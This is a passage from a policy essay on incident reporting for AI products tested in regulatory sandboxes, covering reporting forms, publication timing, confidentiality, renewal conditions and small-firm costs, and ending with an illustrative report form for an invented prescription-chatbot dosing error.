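More has been published on a common reporting form than on any other part of this design. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) began with 88 possible criteria from four existing sources and kept the 29 that appeared in at least three of them or added something essential. According to the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, seven are mandatory, including the description, the type and severity of harm, and the AI system's link to that harm. Anyone can use the framework to report, and it complements national rules rather than replacing them.

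The proposals differ on how much a first report should explain. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD and CSET forms call for detailed information about causes from the start, while the European Commission's form calls for only a likely cause at first and the definitive one in the final report. The Commission's approach suits a 24-hour deadline better, because a firm that must name a cause within a day will guess. Sidhu and colleagues propose linked initial, follow-up and final reports, in which the reporter marks whether facts such as dates are known, estimated or unknown.

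The OECD's form is the better model for recording who was harmed because it covers a wider range of affected groups. The Commission's form concentrates on users, so harm to a cyclist hit by a patient on the wrong sedative would be hard to record.

Gailmard and colleagues would extend existing systems where possible, for example by sending failures of AI medical devices to the FDA. This avoids duplicate work, but it could miss products like the prescription chatbot, because the FDA has not treated Utah's real equivalent as a device. A better design would have the firm file once with the sandbox database, which would send a copy to any agency with its own reporting rule. The U.S. Coast Guard already runs a centre that takes reports of spills and railway accidents and passes them to the responsible agencies. American cybersecurity reporting is instead split among 22 federal agencies, which have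 at least 45 requirements, some of them duplicates.

The database needs shared fields from the beginning. Agarwal and Nene compared two large public databases of AI incidents and found only six compatible fields, which makes their records hard to combine. Ten states that tested similar chatbots would face the same problem if each designed its own form.

### Publication after 90 days

The supervisor should publish a summary of every serious event 90 days after the first report, even if the investigation is still open. The delay would give the firm time to correct early mistakes and repair the fault. The summary would include the harm, the system version, the exposure to date and what the firm changed. The supervisor would publish quarterly counts of all other events.

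The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a more protective design, a federal reporting hub that would allow confidentiality and let only government agencies see sensitive specifications of AI systems. Firms might report more frankly to such a hub. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept their reports out of court. This is a much stronger reason to protect a firm's candid analysis of what went wrong than to hide the fact that a patient nearly died.

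In *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025), Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues argue that regulators should share what they learn as a public good. All eleven reporting systems that Gailmard and colleagues compared give the public some access to data, though sometimes only to summaries or anonymised reports. Researchers have used the FDA's public database of drug reactions to look for early warnings of dangerous interactions that individual reports did not reveal.

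A firm should be allowed to withhold information for only three reasons: it identifies a person, it reveals a security weakness that attackers could still exploit, or it contains technical details that would help a competitor copy the product. The third reason could cover source code or training methods, but not whether an injury occurred, how severe it was, how many similar events there were or how many times the system was used. Secrecy about a security weakness should end when the firm repairs it, or after a fixed period that only the reviewer can extend.

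### When the test ends

Every test should end with a public safety report, including tests that found no harm. The supervisor should write the report and let the firm attach a reply, but should not need the firm's consent to publish it. EU supervisors do need that consent for exit reports. If the chatbot's test ended without a known injury, the report would state how many patients answered follow-up messages, whether anyone searched hospital records, and the highest injury rate still compatible with the result.

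Renewal of an exemption should depend on whether the firm reported incidents fully and repaired known faults. If it depended on having few incidents, firms would gain from hiding them. A firm that reported twelve near misses and fixed their causes should find renewal easier than one that reported none and cannot produce its logs. GovAI recommends that developers plan repairs and that somebody check whether the repairs are made, and a renewal date is a convenient time for that check. A product that is too dangerous should still lose its exemption, but the reason should be the risk to users rather than the firm's report.

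The refundable bond that IAPS proposes is the best alternative to the threat of non-renewal, because it would work even when a firm doesn't want another term. To limit the cost to start-ups, a supervisor could rely on that threat during the test and ask for a small bond only in the final term, to cover the duties that continue afterwards.

Those duties should last as long as harm can reasonably appear. For a 90-day prescription, a year may be enough, while a three-year loan needs at least three years of follow-up. The registration should fix the end date in advance so that firms don't have to monitor former customers forever. Every month, the firm should deposit its logs and a secure list of users with a trusted body, so that somebody can still warn patients if a fault is discovered after the firm has closed.

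### Can small firms do all this?

The paperwork is manageable, but following up patients is expensive. Suppose each of the chatbot's 24 monthly returns takes two hours, three serious events take twelve hours each to report, and 100 smaller events take fifteen minutes each. If the registration and the firm's data for the final report take another 80 hours, the total is 189 hours, or about eight hours a month. Two ten-minute calls to each of 1,000 patients would add 333 hours. These figures are invented, but if they are roughly right, public money would probably help most with follow-up. Matias and Zhang also recommend shared infrastructure that lowers the cost of reporting.

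Gailmard and colleagues suggest lighter reporting duties for those with less scale or technical skill. In a sandbox, the number of people at risk is a better guide to how heavy the duties should be than the size of the firm, because three employees can run a chatbot for thousands of patients. Matias and Zhang would judge risk by a system's autonomy, where it operates and which tools it can use. A supervisor could use those criteria to decide how often the reviewer looks at the logs. A test with twenty users and a human checking every decision might need only a quarterly return.

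Trivial reports would become a problem only in a large programme. By one estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, a test with three injuries would produce 900 near misses over two years, or about 38 a month, which one reviewer could read if the firm grouped them by fault. A thousand such tests would produce about 38,000 a month. The supervisor should then ask for full reports of new faults and only counts of known ones, which is closer to the narrow system that Gailmard and colleagues recommend.

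Removing names is not enough to protect patients' privacy. In a small town, a patient's age, drug and date of admission may be enough for a neighbour to recognise them. Sidhu and colleagues also warn that attackers can recover sensitive information from data that a company has disguised. Public summaries should give age ranges and quarters of the year instead of exact ages and dates, and leave out the hospital. If a case is still recognisable, the supervisor should ask the patient for permission to publish it or include the event only in the totals.

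Some firms will not apply on these terms. In return for disclosure, a supervisor can offer access to pooled industry data, benchmarks and technical support, as Gailmard and colleagues suggest. A well-documented test should also help a careful firm persuade hospitals and insurers to trust its product. The supervisor should ask firms that withdraw for their reasons and publish the answers. If several promising firms withdrew because of the same requirement, the supervisor should reconsider it.

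### A completed report form

The form below covers the invented case in which the chatbot doubled a patient's dose of a blood thinner. It borrows linked reports and certainty labels from Sidhu and colleagues, and adds exposure, how the harm was discovered, and other cases of the same fault. The follow-up found that the chatbot doubled the dose in four of the fifteen renewals for patients who take half tablets. Their risk is therefore much higher than the overall rate of one serious injury in 4,500 renewals, which might look tolerable on its own.

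| Field | Initial report, 15 June | Follow-up, 29 June |
|---|---|---|
| Test, event and fault | Test 07, event 12, fault not yet identified | Fault 5 |
| Category | Life-threatening harm | No change |
| System and version | Prescription chatbot, version 3.2, in use since 1 May | No change |
| What the system did | Renewed warfarin at 5 mg a day instead of 2.5 mg, on 1 June (known) | No change |
| Harm | Internal bleeding from 8 June (estimated); patient in intensive care (known) | Bleeding began on 7 June (known); patient went home on 22 June |
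| People harmed | One patient, aged 74; no bystanders (known) | One more patient with bruising |
| When and how the firm learned | 14 June, 10:20; a hospital pharmacist called after seeing the test number on the label | The firm's first follow-up message was not due until 15 June |
| Likely cause | Unknown | The system read "half a 5 mg tablet" as one tablet (known; engineers reproduced the error) |
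| Harm foreseen at registration | Yes, as "wrong dose" | No change |
| Exposure | 4,500 renewals since 1 January; 1,200 on this version | 15 of the 1,200 were for half tablets |
| Other cases of the same fault | Search under way | Three: one patient bruised, one took the dose unharmed, and a pharmacist corrected the third |
| Immediate action | Firm paused all blood-thinner renewals on 14 June | Physicians now approve every half-tablet renewal; repair due by 15 July |
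| Reviewer's decision | Pause confirmed | Other blood-thinner renewals may restart; first follow-up message moves to day 5 |
| Patient informed | Family told on 15 June | Patient told on 23 June and given contacts for complaints and compensation |
| Withheld from the public | Name, hospital, exact age and dates | No change |
| Public summary due | 13 September | No change |
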